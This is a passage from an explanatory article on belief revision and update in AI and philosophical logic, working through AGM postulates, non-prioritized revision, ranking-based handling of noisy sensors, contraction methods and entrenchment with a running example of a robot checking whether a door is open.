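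Klassen and colleagues let the designer rank the events too. They count the abnormal facts in each history and give some kinds of abnormality priority over others. In one example, both rain and a flood would make the ground wet, but a flood is the more serious abnormality, so an agent that finds the ground wet believes it has rained, even if there was a flood. The robot's designer could give closed doors and recording errors the same priority. If the robot then found three doors closed that it had recorded as open, it would believe it had made one error, such as recording the wrong corridor, rather than that the three doors had been closed separately.

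Including an event can also make a history more plausible. Klassen and colleagues describe money left on a street, where it would be abnormal for it to stay. Without looking again, the agent believes that the money was there at first and that somebody has already taken it. Similarly, a robot that saw a fire door propped open at 9:15 could expect it to be closed by noon.

### Revision and update as one method

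How an agent records time partly determines whether a change of belief counts as revision or update. "The door is open" can be true at 9:15 and false at noon, but "The door is open at 9:15" can't change its truth value, so an agent that gives it up must be correcting an error. An agent that puts a time in every sentence never has to replace one that was once true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the example of the book and the magazine. Revision adds that there was a book at the time of the original information, while update adds that there is one at a later time. Only revision implies that there was no magazine at the start.

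Friedman and Halpern conclude that it is somewhat misleading to say that revision is for a static world and update for a changing one. What revision needs is sentences whose truth does not change. They treat both operations as cases of one method, in which the agent ranks complete histories of the world in advance. When an observation arrives, it discards the histories that conflict with it and leaves the order of the others alone. For the robot, the histories might look like this:

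| Door at 9:15 | Door at noon | Rank | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 0 | The record was right and nothing happened |
| Open | Closed | 1 | Somebody shut the door |
| Closed | Closed | 2 | The robot recorded the door wrongly |
| Closed | Open | 3 | The record was wrong and somebody opened the door |

When the robot sees the closed door at noon, it discards the two histories that end with an open door. The history in which somebody shut the door has the lower rank of the remaining two, so the robot still believes the door was open at 9:15.

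In this framework, revision in the AGM sense gives an infinite rank to every history in which the door changes, which leaves an error as the only explanation. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update allows changes but prefers histories in which anything abnormal happens as late as possible, so an agent that follows it always explains a surprise by a recent change. If the robot last saw the door at 9:15, when it was open, updates every minute, and finds the door shut at noon, it will conclude that somebody shut it within the last minute, although any earlier minute since 9:15 may have been just as likely.

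Friedman and Halpern also tested the objection about time. They took a system that performs update and replaced each sentence with a family of sentences, one for each moment. The rewritten system met every requirement of AGM revision except that it left some histories unranked against each other, which several later versions of revision allow. Much of the difference between update and revision therefore comes from whether the language attaches times to its sentences. The robot still has to decide whether its old belief was wrong or the world has changed, but it now uses a single ranking to do so, and its designer can see what that ranking assumes.

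Ranking histories also makes irreversible changes easier to handle. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update can move any state to one where the new sentence is true, unless that sentence is a contradiction. An agent using update that believed a vase was broken and then saw it whole would conclude that the vase had become whole again. If the agent instead ranks histories and rules out every one in which a broken vase becomes whole, it concludes that the vase was never broken.

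The disadvantage is that there are too many histories to rank one by one. Two yes-or-no facts at ten moments give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so a practical agent has to describe its ranking with rules like those of the situation calculus.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

A robot that mistakes its own errors for changes in the world will record events that never happened. Suppose a reflection makes a closed door look open from one end of a corridor. Each time the robot drives to the other end, it sees that the door is closed and concludes that somebody has just shut it. It will record the door opening and closing many times a day, always when the robot moves, while any log kept by the door itself will show no such events. The robot may also start to avoid the route because the door seems unreliable.

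The opposite mistake gives the robot false beliefs about the past. If somebody shut the door at 11:30 and the robot concludes that it was never open, that conclusion may contradict other records, such as the robot's note that it drove through at 9:40. The robot may also start treating a working camera as unreliable. Programmers can look for this fault by checking each corrected belief about the past against other records from the same time.

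If the robot revises only its present beliefs and not the earlier ones behind them, it can end up believing in a state that its actions could not have produced, like the white litmus paper after the dip. A program can detect this by working out what the robot's actions would have produced from every possible starting state, then checking whether its current beliefs fit at least one of the results.

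## Deciding whether to believe the observation

So far the robot has treated its noon picture of a closed door as correct. But somebody in a grey coat may have been standing in the doorway, or the image software may have made a mistake. If the robot believes the picture, it has to give up an older belief, so it should first decide whether to believe the picture.

AGM revision leaves no room for this decision because it obeys the success postulate, which in symbols is

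p ∈ K \* p

where ∈ means "is in". In 1989 the philosopher Hans Rott counted this postulate among those "beyond controversy", as Friedman and Halpern report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls it the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision.

### The dispute over the success postulate

Gärdenfors gives the main defence of the postulate. He takes a belief set to contain the sentences that an agent accepts as true and assumes that the agent revises by *p* only once it has accepted *p*. The postulate then holds almost by definition. For example, the robot might have a separate program that compares three pictures of the door and passes on "closed" only if all three agree. The revision function could then reasonably add whatever it receives to the robot's beliefs.

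This defence moves the decision to an earlier stage but leaves open how to make it. Friedman and Halpern point out that whether an agent should accept an observation depends on what it already believes. A program without access to the robot's beliefs can't distinguish an ordinary report, such as "the door is closed", from an extraordinary one, such as "the wall has gone".

Without such a program, the robot must always believe its latest reading. If five pictures show a closed door and a sixth shows an open one, the robot must believe that the door is open. If the same six pictures had arrived with the open door first, it would have to believe that the door is closed.

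The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two objections. The first is that an agent that receives a self-contradictory sentence, perhaps in a garbled message, would have to believe it and therefore every other sentence too. The second is that an agent may reasonably find some consistent sentences so implausible that nothing could make it believe them.

A designer can keep the postulate for sentences that have already passed a check, but then has to build the check somewhere else.

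### Four ways to refuse an observation

Researchers call an operation non-prioritized if it doesn't automatically prefer new information to old. Fermé, Garapa and Reis's book *Non-prioritized Belief Change* (2026) summarises and classifies the models proposed since 1985. Part of the motive for these operations is that a model of how humans revise their beliefs shouldn't always make the agent believe everything it hears, which is the starting point of *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* (2021). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four of the main operations.

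**Semi-revision** treats the observation as one more sentence in the belief base, with no special protection:

1. Add *p* to the base, even if this causes a contradiction.
2. Make the base consistent again by removing its more dispensable sentences, which may include *p*.

Suppose the robot adds *¬c*, "the route is not clear", to a base that contains *o* and *o → c*. If it values a single range reading less than either older sentence, it drops *¬c* and returns to its original base. If it values *o*, its belief about the door, least, it drops *o* and keeps *¬c*.

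This procedure works on a belief base but not on a belief set, because all inconsistent belief sets are the same. An agent that uses belief sets must instead decide whether to accept *p* before adding it, as in the next two operations.

**Screened revision**, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, protects a core of beliefs. The agent accepts an observation only if it is consistent with the core, and then revises without removing anything from the core. The robot's designer might protect the floor plan, including the sentence that a solid wall separates rooms 12 and 14. If somebody leans a mirror against that wall and the camera reports an opening, the robot ignores the report. It still accepts *¬c*, which doesn't conflict with the floor plan, and gives up either *o* or the rule. The drawback is that the robot will never believe there is an opening, even if builders knock through the wall.

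**Credibility-limited revision** uses a fixed set C of credible sentences. If *p* is in C, the agent revises by *p* as usual. Otherwise, its beliefs stay the same. The designer might include in C every sentence about whether a door is open or closed, and leave out every sentence about where the rooms are. The robot would then believe a report that door 12 is closed and ignore a report that room 12 has moved across the corridor. C doesn't take sources into account, so "door 12 is closed" counts as credible whether it comes from a new camera or a smeared one. A designer who wants to treat the two cameras differently needs a separate set for each.

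Refusing to accept a sentence is closely related to refusing to give one up. AGM revision by *p* amounts to contracting by *¬p* and then adding *p*, so an agent that will not give up *¬p* can't accept *p* and stay consistent. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023) study this kind of connection for belief bases in *Levi and Harper identities for non-prioritized belief base change*.

**Selective revision** lets the agent accept part of an observation. A function *f* turns the incoming sentence into a weaker one, and the agent revises by that:

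K ∘ p = K \* f(p)

If *f(p)* follows logically from *p*, the agent never adds anything that the observation didn't contain. Suppose a second robot sends the message "door 12 is closed and the lift is out of order". The first robot rode in the lift a minute ago, so its function *f* keeps only "door 12 is closed". Semi-revision is the special case in which *f* keeps either everything or nothing.

A weakness of all four operations is that rejecting an observation leaves the agent's beliefs exactly as they were, so the tenth identical report has no more effect than the first. A robot that rejects one picture of a closed door will also reject the next nine, unless its designer adds a way to count them.

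### Revising by "the robot observed *p*"

Boutilier and colleagues solve this problem by distinguishing between observing *p* and *p* being true. An observation that the agent doesn't yet believe still changes how it ranks the possible states, which makes the agent more willing to believe the same observation next time.

The designer supplies two kinds of rank:

- a starting rank for each state of the world
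- for each state and each possible report, a rank for how surprising that report would be if the world were in that state.

This assumes that the state doesn't change and that each report depends only on the state, not on earlier reports. When the agent observes *p*, it calculates a new rank for every state *w*:

new rank of *w* = rank of the report *p* in *w* + old rank of *w* − *m*

where *m* is the smallest value that the sum of the first two terms takes in any state. The two ranks add up because both surprises must have happened if *w* is the true state. Subtracting *m* brings the most plausible state back to 0. The rule is the counterpart of Bayes' rule for probabilities, with addition in place of multiplication.

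Suppose the robot believes that the door is open, so "open" has rank 0 and "closed" has rank 2. A report of "closed" has rank 0 if the door is closed and rank 1 if it is open, because the camera is sometimes wrong. After one such report, the sum for "open" is 1 + 0 = 1 and the sum for "closed" is 0 + 2 = 2. Subtracting the smaller sum from both gives "open" a new rank of 0 and "closed" a new rank of 1. The robot still believes that the door is open, but less firmly than before.

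| Reports of "closed" | Rank of "open" | Rank of "closed" | What the robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | The door is open |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The door is open |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | The door is closed |

Reports of "open" can work the same way in reverse, with rank 0 if the door is open and 1 if it is closed. Each one then cancels a report of "closed". The robot believes the door is closed whenever reports of "closed" outnumber reports of "open" by at least three, regardless of their order. With five pictures of a closed door and one of an open door, it believes the door is closed even if the picture of the open door came last.

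The number of reports needed depends on the sensor's reliability. If a false report of "closed" had rank 3, a single report would be enough, because a camera error would be more surprising than a closed door. The designer can therefore use the same rule for good and bad sensors and change only the ranks.

### When repeated reports can be trusted

The rule doesn't require a report to be evidence for its content. If a fault swaps the sensor's two outputs and the robot's ranks allow for this, a report of "closed" will make the robot believe the door is open. Boutilier and colleagues therefore examine three conditions that would make reports trustworthy.

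They call observations informative if, in every state, a true report is less surprising than a false one. This sounds like enough, but it isn't. Imagine a glass door that usually gives the range sensor no reading at all. When the door is closed, the glass deflects most of the beam, so any report is rare. When it is open, people walking through sometimes cause a false report of "closed". The ranks might be:

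| True state | No reading | Report of "closed" | Report of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Door open | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In each row the true report has a lower rank than the false one, so the observations are informative. But a report of "closed" is less surprising when the door is open (2) than when it is closed (3). After *n* such reports, the ranks add up to 3*n* for a closed door and 2*n* for an open one. If the robot thought both states equally plausible at first, every report of "closed" makes it more confident that the door is open.

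The numbers come from Boutilier and colleagues, who apply them to the example of the market researcher described earlier. Suppose that people who earn over $100,000 usually leave the salary question blank, and that people who earn $90,000 are more likely to claim $100,000 than people who really earn it. Each answer of "$100,000" is then better evidence that the person earns $90,000 than that they earn $100,000.

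Credible observations avoid this problem. An observation of *p* is credible if it is less surprising in every state where *p* is true than in any state where *p* is false. The condition compares the same report across states, down a column of the table and not along a row. If all observations are credible, two things follow:

- An agent that doesn't already believe *¬p* will believe *p* after observing it once.
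- An agent that believes *¬p* will believe *p* after observing it enough times, as long as it hasn't ruled *p* out.

The camera in the earlier example meets this condition. The robot initially believed that the door was open. Two reports left it undecided, and one more was enough to convince it that the door was closed.

Informative observations are also credible if the chance that the agent tests for *p* is the same in every state. The glass door example doesn't meet this requirement because the sensor returns a reading more often when the door is open. Boutilier and colleagues admit that the requirement doesn't seem very natural.

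Reports can easily lose their credibility when a designer adds detail to the states. Suppose the robot also considers that its camera may be smeared so that it always reports "closed". In the state "door open, camera smeared", a report of "closed" has rank 0, the same as when the door really is closed, so the reports are no longer credible. If that state starts at rank 1 and "door closed, camera working" starts at rank 2, the robot will conclude after two reports that the camera is smeared, and it will never conclude that the door is closed, however many reports it receives. It may well be right about the camera, but it needs a different kind of evidence to check this, such as a reading from another sensor.

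Accurate observations are never false, so a report of *p* has an infinite rank in every state where *p* is false. One report eliminates all those states, and the success postulate holds again. The postulate therefore describes an agent that knows its observations can't be wrong. Recovering the rest of AGM also requires every test to be equally and highly likely in every state.

Delgrande reaches a similar result with probabilities in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors*. His agent collects states in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then believes whatever is true in all of them. One report of *p* may not make the agent believe *p*, but enough repeated reports always will, unless it initially gave *p* a probability of zero.

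An odd side effect of Delgrande's method is that an agent can lose a belief that the new report doesn't contradict. Suppose the threshold for belief is 90 per cent, and the agent is 92 per cent sure that the door is open and 52 per cent sure that the lift works. A report that the lift works, from a source that is right nine times in ten, can make the agent believe that the lift works and stop believing that the door is open. In Delgrande's figures, the report lowers the probability that the door is open from 92 to about 89 per cent.

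### Ranking whole sequences of reports

The general form of Boutilier and colleagues' model also covers reports that depend on earlier ones. The designer then has to rank whole sequences of reports, which is easy to get wrong, and Boutilier and colleagues make a mistake of this kind in their salary survey.

Writing S for the salary in tens of thousands, the researcher considers these patterns of answers to three questionnaires:

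| Pattern | Answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates more each time | S+1, S+2, S+3 | 0 |
| Exaggerates by the same amount | S+2, S+2, S+2 | 0 |
| Exaggerates reluctantly | S, S+1, S+1 | 1 |
| Tells the truth | S, S, S | 2 |
| Anything else | any other sequence | 3 |

She also gives rank 3 to every history in which the salary is not $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. The first two answers are 6 and 7, as before, and the third is 7 again. Boutilier and colleagues write that she now believes the salary is $60,000 and that the person exaggerates reluctantly.

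That conclusion doesn't follow from the ranks. The sequence 6, 7, 7 fits none of the named patterns for a salary of $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, so each of those salaries has rank 3. A salary of $60,000 fits the reluctant pattern, but it also has rank 3, as does every other salary. The researcher should therefore have no opinion about the salary.

The ranks need two changes to produce the published conclusion. The rank of an unexpected salary could be 3 plus the rank of its pattern, and the rank of "anything else" could be 5. A salary of $60,000 would then have rank 3 + 1 = 4, the three expected salaries would have rank 5, and every other salary would have rank 8. The slip doesn't affect the theory, but it shows why designers prefer to assume that each report depends only on the state.

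### Rejecting the report or changing the history

An agent that doubts an observation may also doubt its beliefs about what has happened since it last looked. Hunter and Delgrande (2015), in *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories*, rank the initial states, the actions at each moment and the observations on one scale, then add up the ranks along each possible history. The agent believes the history with the lowest total.

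In their example, Bob leaves a cookie on his desk. Alice, a friend who has shared cookies with him before, is at the desk first, and Eve is there later. Trent, whom Bob trusts, then tells him that someone has taken a bite. Bob could explain this in four ways:

| Explanation | Total rank |
|---|---|
| Alice bit the cookie | 1 |
| Eve bit the cookie | 3 |
| Trent is wrong | 9 |
| Somebody had bitten it before Bob left | 9 |

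Bob believes Trent and concludes that Alice bit the cookie. If he had given rank 2 to a false report from Trent and rank 4 to a bite by Alice, he would have rejected the report and believed that the cookie was still whole.

The robot can compare explanations for a closed door in the same way. During the day, somebody shutting the door is more plausible than a camera error. At three in the morning, with the building locked, a camera error may be more plausible, so the robot should reject a picture it would have believed at noon.

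Hunter and Delgrande also let the designer give some observations more weight than others. Doubling the weight at each step can make the agent strictly prefer recent observations. This may suit a door that people use all day, but the agent will again trust the last reading over all the earlier ones.

### Noisy sensing in the situation calculus

The situation calculus of Shapiro and colleagues, described earlier, relies on accurate sensors. Ma, Liu and Miller (2012), in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, show what one wrong reading can do in an example with two rooms. The agent is in room 1 and both lights are off. It considers two situations possible:

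- It is in room 2 and both lights are on (rank 0).
- It is in room 1 and both lights are off (rank 1).

The agent's light sensor wrongly returns "on", so the agent removes the second situation, which is the true one. Its location sensor then correctly returns "room 1", so the agent removes the first situation as well. The agent has no situations left and can't continue.

Ma and colleagues keep every situation and change its rank instead. The rank of a situation that conflicts with a reading goes up by a fixed amount, and the ranks of the situations that fit go down until the most plausible of them is at 0. In the example, the wrong light reading makes the true situation less plausible, and the location reading then brings it back to rank 0.

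This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but the agent still doesn't weigh its readings. The fixed amount is large enough to make every situation that conflicts with a reading less plausible than the best one that fits, so the agent always believes the latest reading. Ma and colleagues prove that this holds and consider it desirable. They also prove that if errors are very rare and accurate sensing could identify the true situation, the agent's beliefs will be right almost all the time in the long run. The guarantee is much weaker when errors are more frequent. If the agent needs three readings to identify the situation and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the theorem guarantees correct beliefs only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

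Other researchers use probabilities from the start. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque give the agent degrees of belief that change as it acts and senses, and allow for errors in its actions as well as its sensors. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) also covers continuous quantities, such as the distance to a wall.

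### Beliefs that flip and beliefs that never move

An agent that trusts its observations too much changes its mind with every error. Suppose a door stays closed for eight hours, and a robot checks it once a minute with a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. If the robot always believes the latest reading, its belief will change about 86 times that day. It may set off for the door, turn back and set off again. A programmer can detect this fault by comparing how often the belief changes with how often the door moves.

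The rank rule prevents the flipping but can make the robot too slow to change its beliefs. After those eight hours, the robot has about 432 reports of "closed" and 48 of "open". If it started with the ranks in the earlier example, "open" now has rank 382. If somebody then opens the door, the robot will need roughly another eight hours of readings to notice. This happens because the rule assumes that the state of the world never changes, so old evidence keeps its full weight.

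The designer can correct this by allowing for change between readings, as in the previous step. If somebody opening the door within any given minute has rank 3, "open" can be at most 3 ranks above "closed" when the next reading arrives, because the door may have just opened. Four "open" readings in a row are then enough to change the robot's belief, but a single false one is not.

A belief can also be stuck because the designer made it impossible to revise, by protecting it in a core, leaving its negation out of the credible sentences, or giving its negation an infinite rank or a probability of zero. The robot will then reject every report that contradicts the belief, without any visible error. A log of rejected observations makes this fault easier to find. If the log shows that the camera and the range sensor have both reported an opening between rooms 12 and 14 every day for a week, the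 floor plan is probably out of date.

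## Choosing which beliefs to give up

Suppose the robot has accepted *¬c*, "the route is not clear", and has concluded that one of its older beliefs was false all along. Its belief base contains *o*, "the door is open", and the rule *o → c*. It has to give up *o*, the rule, or both.

Logic doesn't determine which beliefs an agent should give up, but the postulates of Alchourrón and colleagues limit the choice. Freund and Lehmann (1994) explain in *Belief revision and rational inference* that Alchourrón and colleagues prescribed no particular method because they thought there was probably no single best one.

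### The postulates for revision

The first six postulates in the table are basic, and the last two are supplementary. K is the agent's belief set and *p* is the new sentence.

| Postulate | Requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | The agent gains only what follows from *p* and its old beliefs together. |
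| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If *p* doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K \* p is consistent if p is | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if the new sentence is one. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K \* p = K \* q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K \* (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K \* p) + q | Learning *p* and *q* together gives the agent no belief that it wouldn't get by revising by *p* and then adding *q*. |
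| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K \* p, then (K \* p) + q ⊆ K \* (p ∧ q) | If *q* is consistent with the beliefs after revising by *p*, learning both together gives the agent everything it would get by the two steps. |

The two supplementary postulates are easier to grasp in a form that Hans Rott found. He showed that, for any operation satisfying the basic six, they are together equivalent to a condition on how the operation handles "or" sentences. Suppose the robot hears that the door or the lift is out of order. Its new beliefs must be those it would have had if it had heard that the door was out of order, those it would have had if it had heard that the lift was, or only the beliefs common to both sets.

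Vacuity, like Success, has critics. Lin gives the example of an agent who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she gives up her beliefs about both but still believes that Satie is French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is consistent with her current beliefs, so Vacuity requires her to go on believing that Satie is French and to conclude that all three composers are French. But it seems just as reasonable to suspect that all three are Italian. Lin treats this as an apparent counterexample that a defender might explain away. The agent's doubt depends on remembering why she gave up her belief about Verdi, and a belief set doesn't record that.

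### Removing before adding

The standard way to build a revision is the Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first contracts its beliefs by the negation of the new sentence, then adds the sentence. For example, to revise by *¬c*, the robot removes enough beliefs that *c* no longer follows from the rest, then adds *¬c*. Adding the sentence involves no choice, so the agent's only choice is which beliefs to remove during the contraction.

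A contraction should remove no more than it has to, so the natural candidates to keep are the largest subsets of the base that don't imply *c*. Researchers call these remainders. The robot has two, {*o*} and {*o → c*}. It can keep either one, or only their intersection, which is empty here.

| What the robot keeps | Base after adding *¬c* | What it then believes |
|---|---|---|
| *o* | *o*, *¬c* | The door is open, the route is blocked anyway, and the rule is false |
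| *o → c* | *o → c*, *¬c* | The door is closed |
| Only what the two share | *¬c* | The route is blocked, and it has no opinion about the door or the rule |

The third option may look wasteful, but it suits a robot that has no reason to prefer one remainder to the other. Alchourrón and colleagues' method, partial meet contraction, allows all three. A selection function γ picks the best remainders, possibly several, and the agent keeps the sentences that all of them contain:

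K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Here K ⊥ p is the set of remainders, and ⋂ gives the beliefs shared by all the remainders that γ picks. If γ always picks exactly one remainder, the operation is a maxichoice contraction. If it always picks all of them, the operation is a full meet contraction. The same definition works for a belief base.

If the base also contains *b*, "the battery is charged", the remainders are {*o*, *b*} and {*o → c*, *b*}. Both contain *b*, so the robot keeps its battery belief whatever it decides about the door.

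### Cutting the arguments instead

Kernel contraction starts with the kernels for *c*, which are the minimal sets of sentences in the base that imply *c*. The robot's base has one, {*o*, *o → c*}, which is the minimal conflict set from the consistency check with the percept removed. An incision function selects at least one sentence from every kernel, and the agent removes the selected sentences. The remaining sentences no longer imply *c* because they don't contain a complete kernel.

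On a belief base, every partial meet contraction is also a kernel contraction, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the robot believes *o*, the message *m* that another robot has just driven through, and a single rule, *(o ∨ m) → c*, where ∨ means "or". There are two kernels:

- *o* and the rule
- *m* and the rule

An incision function might select *o* from the first and the rule from the second, leaving only *m*. But removing the rule alone would have broken both kernels, so the robot didn't need to give up *o*. Partial meet contraction can't produce this result, because the remainders are {*o*, *m*} and {the rule}, and no selection of them leaves just *m*. A designer who uses kernels should therefore put back any removed sentence that the base can then hold without implying *c* again.

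### Ordering states and ordering beliefs

A selection function could choose differently each time for no reason. To make it systematic, the designer gives it an ordering. The plausibility ranks described earlier are one, and Adam Grove drew the same idea in 1988 as a set of nested spheres. The innermost sphere contains the states that fit everything the agent believes, and each larger sphere adds states that are more surprising. With the robot's original ranks, the spheres grow like this:

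1. door open, route clear (rank 0)
2. add door closed, route not clear (rank 1)
3. add door open, route not clear (rank 2)
4. add door closed, route clear (rank 3)

To revise by *¬c*, the robot finds the smallest sphere that contains a blocked-route state and keeps only the blocked-route states in that sphere. Here that is the second sphere, which contains one such state, so the robot concludes, as before, that the door is closed. To contract by *c* without adding *¬c*, the robot keeps the state in the innermost sphere and adds the closed-door state as a second possibility.

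Spheres also show the problem with using either extreme method on a belief set. Maxichoice contraction adds a single blocked-route state. When the robot then adds *¬c*, only that state remains, so the robot has a belief about every question, including whether the lift works, even if it knows nothing about the lift. Full meet contraction adds every blocked-route state, including those in which the battery is flat. After adding *¬c*, the robot believes only *¬c* and its consequences. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) reports that Rott calls full meet revision "amnesic".

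Gärdenfors proposed ordering the beliefs themselves by entrenchment, which is how unwilling the agent is to give each one up. If the agent has already ranked states by how surprising they are, it can calculate a belief's entrenchment as the rank of the least surprising state in which the belief is false.

| Belief | Least surprising state in which it is false | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| *o* | Door closed, route not clear | 1 |
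| *c* | Door closed, route not clear | 1 |
| *o ∨ c* | Door closed, route not clear | 1 |
| *o → c* | Door open, route not clear | 2 |

Under Gärdenfors's condition, an agent giving up *p* can keep another belief *q* if *p ∨ q* is more entrenched than *p*. When the robot gives up *c*, it can't keep *o*, because *o ∨ c* is no more entrenched than *c*. It can keep the rule, because "*c* or the rule" is equivalent to the rule, which has entrenchment 2. The spheres give the same result.

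Comparing *q* directly with *p* would be simpler but would remove too many beliefs. Suppose a flat battery also has rank 1, and the ranks of independent surprises add. The belief *b* that the battery is not flat is then exactly as entrenched as *c*, so a direct comparison would remove it. But *b ∨ c* is false only if the battery is flat and the route is blocked, which has rank 2, so Gärdenfors's rule keeps *b*.

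A designer can't assign entrenchments freely. The order has to be transitive, with sentences the agent doesn't believe at the bottom and only logical truths at the top. If *p* implies *q*, then *q* must be at least as entrenched as *p*, because the agent can't give up *q* and keep *p*. A conjunction must be as entrenched as its less entrenched half, because giving up that half is enough to give up the conjunction. Since *o* and the rule together imply *c*, *c* must be at least as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two.

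### What the representation theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that a list of postulates and a method of construction describe exactly the same operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the main ones:

- A revision of a belief set satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if some partial meet contraction, followed by adding the new sentence, produces it.
- It also satisfies both supplementary postulates if and only if the selection function always picks the best remainders according to a transitive preference. Entrenchment and spheres produce exactly these operations too.
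- A contraction of a belief base is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies four postulates. These are success, inclusion, a condition called Relevance that forbids needless losses, and one called Uniformity. Uniformity requires the same result for two sentences that follow from exactly the same parts of the base.

Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* presents a result by Katsuno and Mendelzon for languages with finitely many basic facts. In these languages, revising according to the postulates always amounts to choosing the most plausible states in some ordering.

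These results save a programmer work. Code that picks the lowest-ranked states satisfies all eight postulates, so nobody has to test each one separately.

The theorems don't determine which ordering to use. The robot has one believed state and three others, which can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed. All 13 satisfy every postulate. When *¬c* arrives, five of them lead the robot to conclude that the door is closed, five that the door is open and the rule is false, and three leave it undecided.

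They also don't show that an agent ought to obey the postulates. Lin points out that most theories of belief revision make claims only about perfectly rational agents, and uses an example to show why it is hard to extend them to other agents. An agent believed A, learned an unrelated B, and for no good reason switched to believing *¬*A. Now it learns C, which is consistent with its current beliefs. Vacuity requires it to keep *¬*A, although going back to A would be sensible. A robot with a bug in its revision code would have the same problem, because fixing the code wouldn't remove the false beliefs the bug had caused.

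### Where the ordering comes from

The theory leaves the designer to find an ordering, but there are several things to go on:

- The source of a belief. A sentence from the building's floor plan can rank above one from a camera, and a camera reading above an unconfirmed message.
- Its age. *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences* defines a belief state as a sequence with the most recent beliefs last, and mentions the trustworthiness of sources as another possible order. Age matters most for things that change often, such as doors.
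- Its generality. Gärdenfors's original idea was that laws of nature should usually outlast beliefs about single facts, because they explain more.
- The cost of being wrong. Levi argues for keeping the beliefs that are most valuable for the agent's goals.

These criteria can conflict. The robot's rule is more general than its belief about the door, which is a reason to keep the rule. But if the robot learned the rule from three trips down one corridor and saw the open door with a good camera, the belief about the door has the more reliable source, which is a reason to keep that belief instead. The designer has to decide which criterion takes priority, or combine them in a score.

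It is safer to order beliefs by how likely they are to be true, and to consider the damage a mistake could do when choosing how to act. If the robot's designer makes "the stairs are blocked off" almost impossible to give up because a fall would be expensive, the robot may go on believing it after somebody removes the barrier, which makes a fall more likely.

The requirement that every two beliefs be comparable in the ordering may also be too strong. Almeida and Casals report Rott's objection that orderings which meet it can misrepresent how a belief's importance varies with context. In 1991 Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz dropped the requirement. The agent may then have several acceptable results, and it must either pick one by some further method or keep only the beliefs they all share.

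### Belief bases and belief sets compared

The choice depends on how an agent stores its beliefs as well as on an ordering, as in the earlier example of two robots with identical belief sets. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the MP's vote, Abe and Bob even end up with opposite beliefs. Let *p* be the sentence that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and *q* the sentence that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains *p* and *q*. Bob's contains *p* and *p ↔ q* (*p* and *q* are either both true or both false), so their belief sets are identical.

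Both then learn that the party won't support the subsidy, so each replaces one sentence, *p*, with *¬p*. Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, but Bob's other belief now implies that she won't.

A theory with only belief sets can reproduce this by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, one that favors keeping *q* and one that favors keeping *p ↔ q*. A belief base makes the difference easier to see because it shows which beliefs the agent holds in their own right. A belief set contains both "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*" and "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" without distinguishing between them, though nobody would want to keep the second for its own sake.

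A drawback of bases is that the result can depend on how the beliefs are written. Konieczny's formulation for finite bases requires equivalent bases to give the same result. Abe and Bob violate this requirement for good reason, but an accident of wording can also violate it. Suppose a programmer stores *o* and *b* as the single sentence *o ∧ b*, "the door is open and the battery is charged". If the robot decides to give up its door belief, it has to remove the whole sentence, so it loses its battery belief too.

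A base can also lose the useful part of a rule. If the robot deletes *o → c*, it loses the weaker rule that an open door means a clear route when no trolley is in the way, unless the base stores that rule separately. Researchers who maintain ontologies (large collections of definitions and rules about a subject) have a similar problem. Almeida and Casals describe recent work, including papers from 2024, that adapts contraction to ontologies and looks for repairs that lose as little information as possible. They argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for builders of real agents to use.

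### Adding first or removing first

The Levi identity removes *c* before adding *¬c*. An agent with a belief base can also do it the other way round:

- Internal revision: (B ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p}. Remove first, so that the agent briefly believes neither *p* nor *¬p*.
- External revision: (B ∪ {p}) ÷ ¬p. Add first, so that the agent briefly believes both.

Here B is the base and ∪ {p} means adding *p* to the stored sentences. Like semi-revision, external revision doesn't work on belief sets, because all inconsistent belief sets are the same.

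The order matters if the choice depends on what is in the base. Suppose the robot keeps its rule unless the base includes the belief that something is standing in the doorway, in which case it keeps *o*. The camera reports that the route is not clear and that a trolley is in the doorway. In internal revision, the robot chooses before storing the report, so it keeps the rule and concludes that the door is closed. In external revision, the robot stores the report first, so it keeps *o* and drops the rule. The second result is better because the trolley explains the blocked route better than a closed door does.

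External revision is riskier than internal revision if something interrupts it. A robot that has to act halfway through external revision would have a contradictory base, while one using internal revision would only have too few beliefs. The robot can avoid this by working on a copy of the base, as in the consistency check.

### Whether a lost belief should come back

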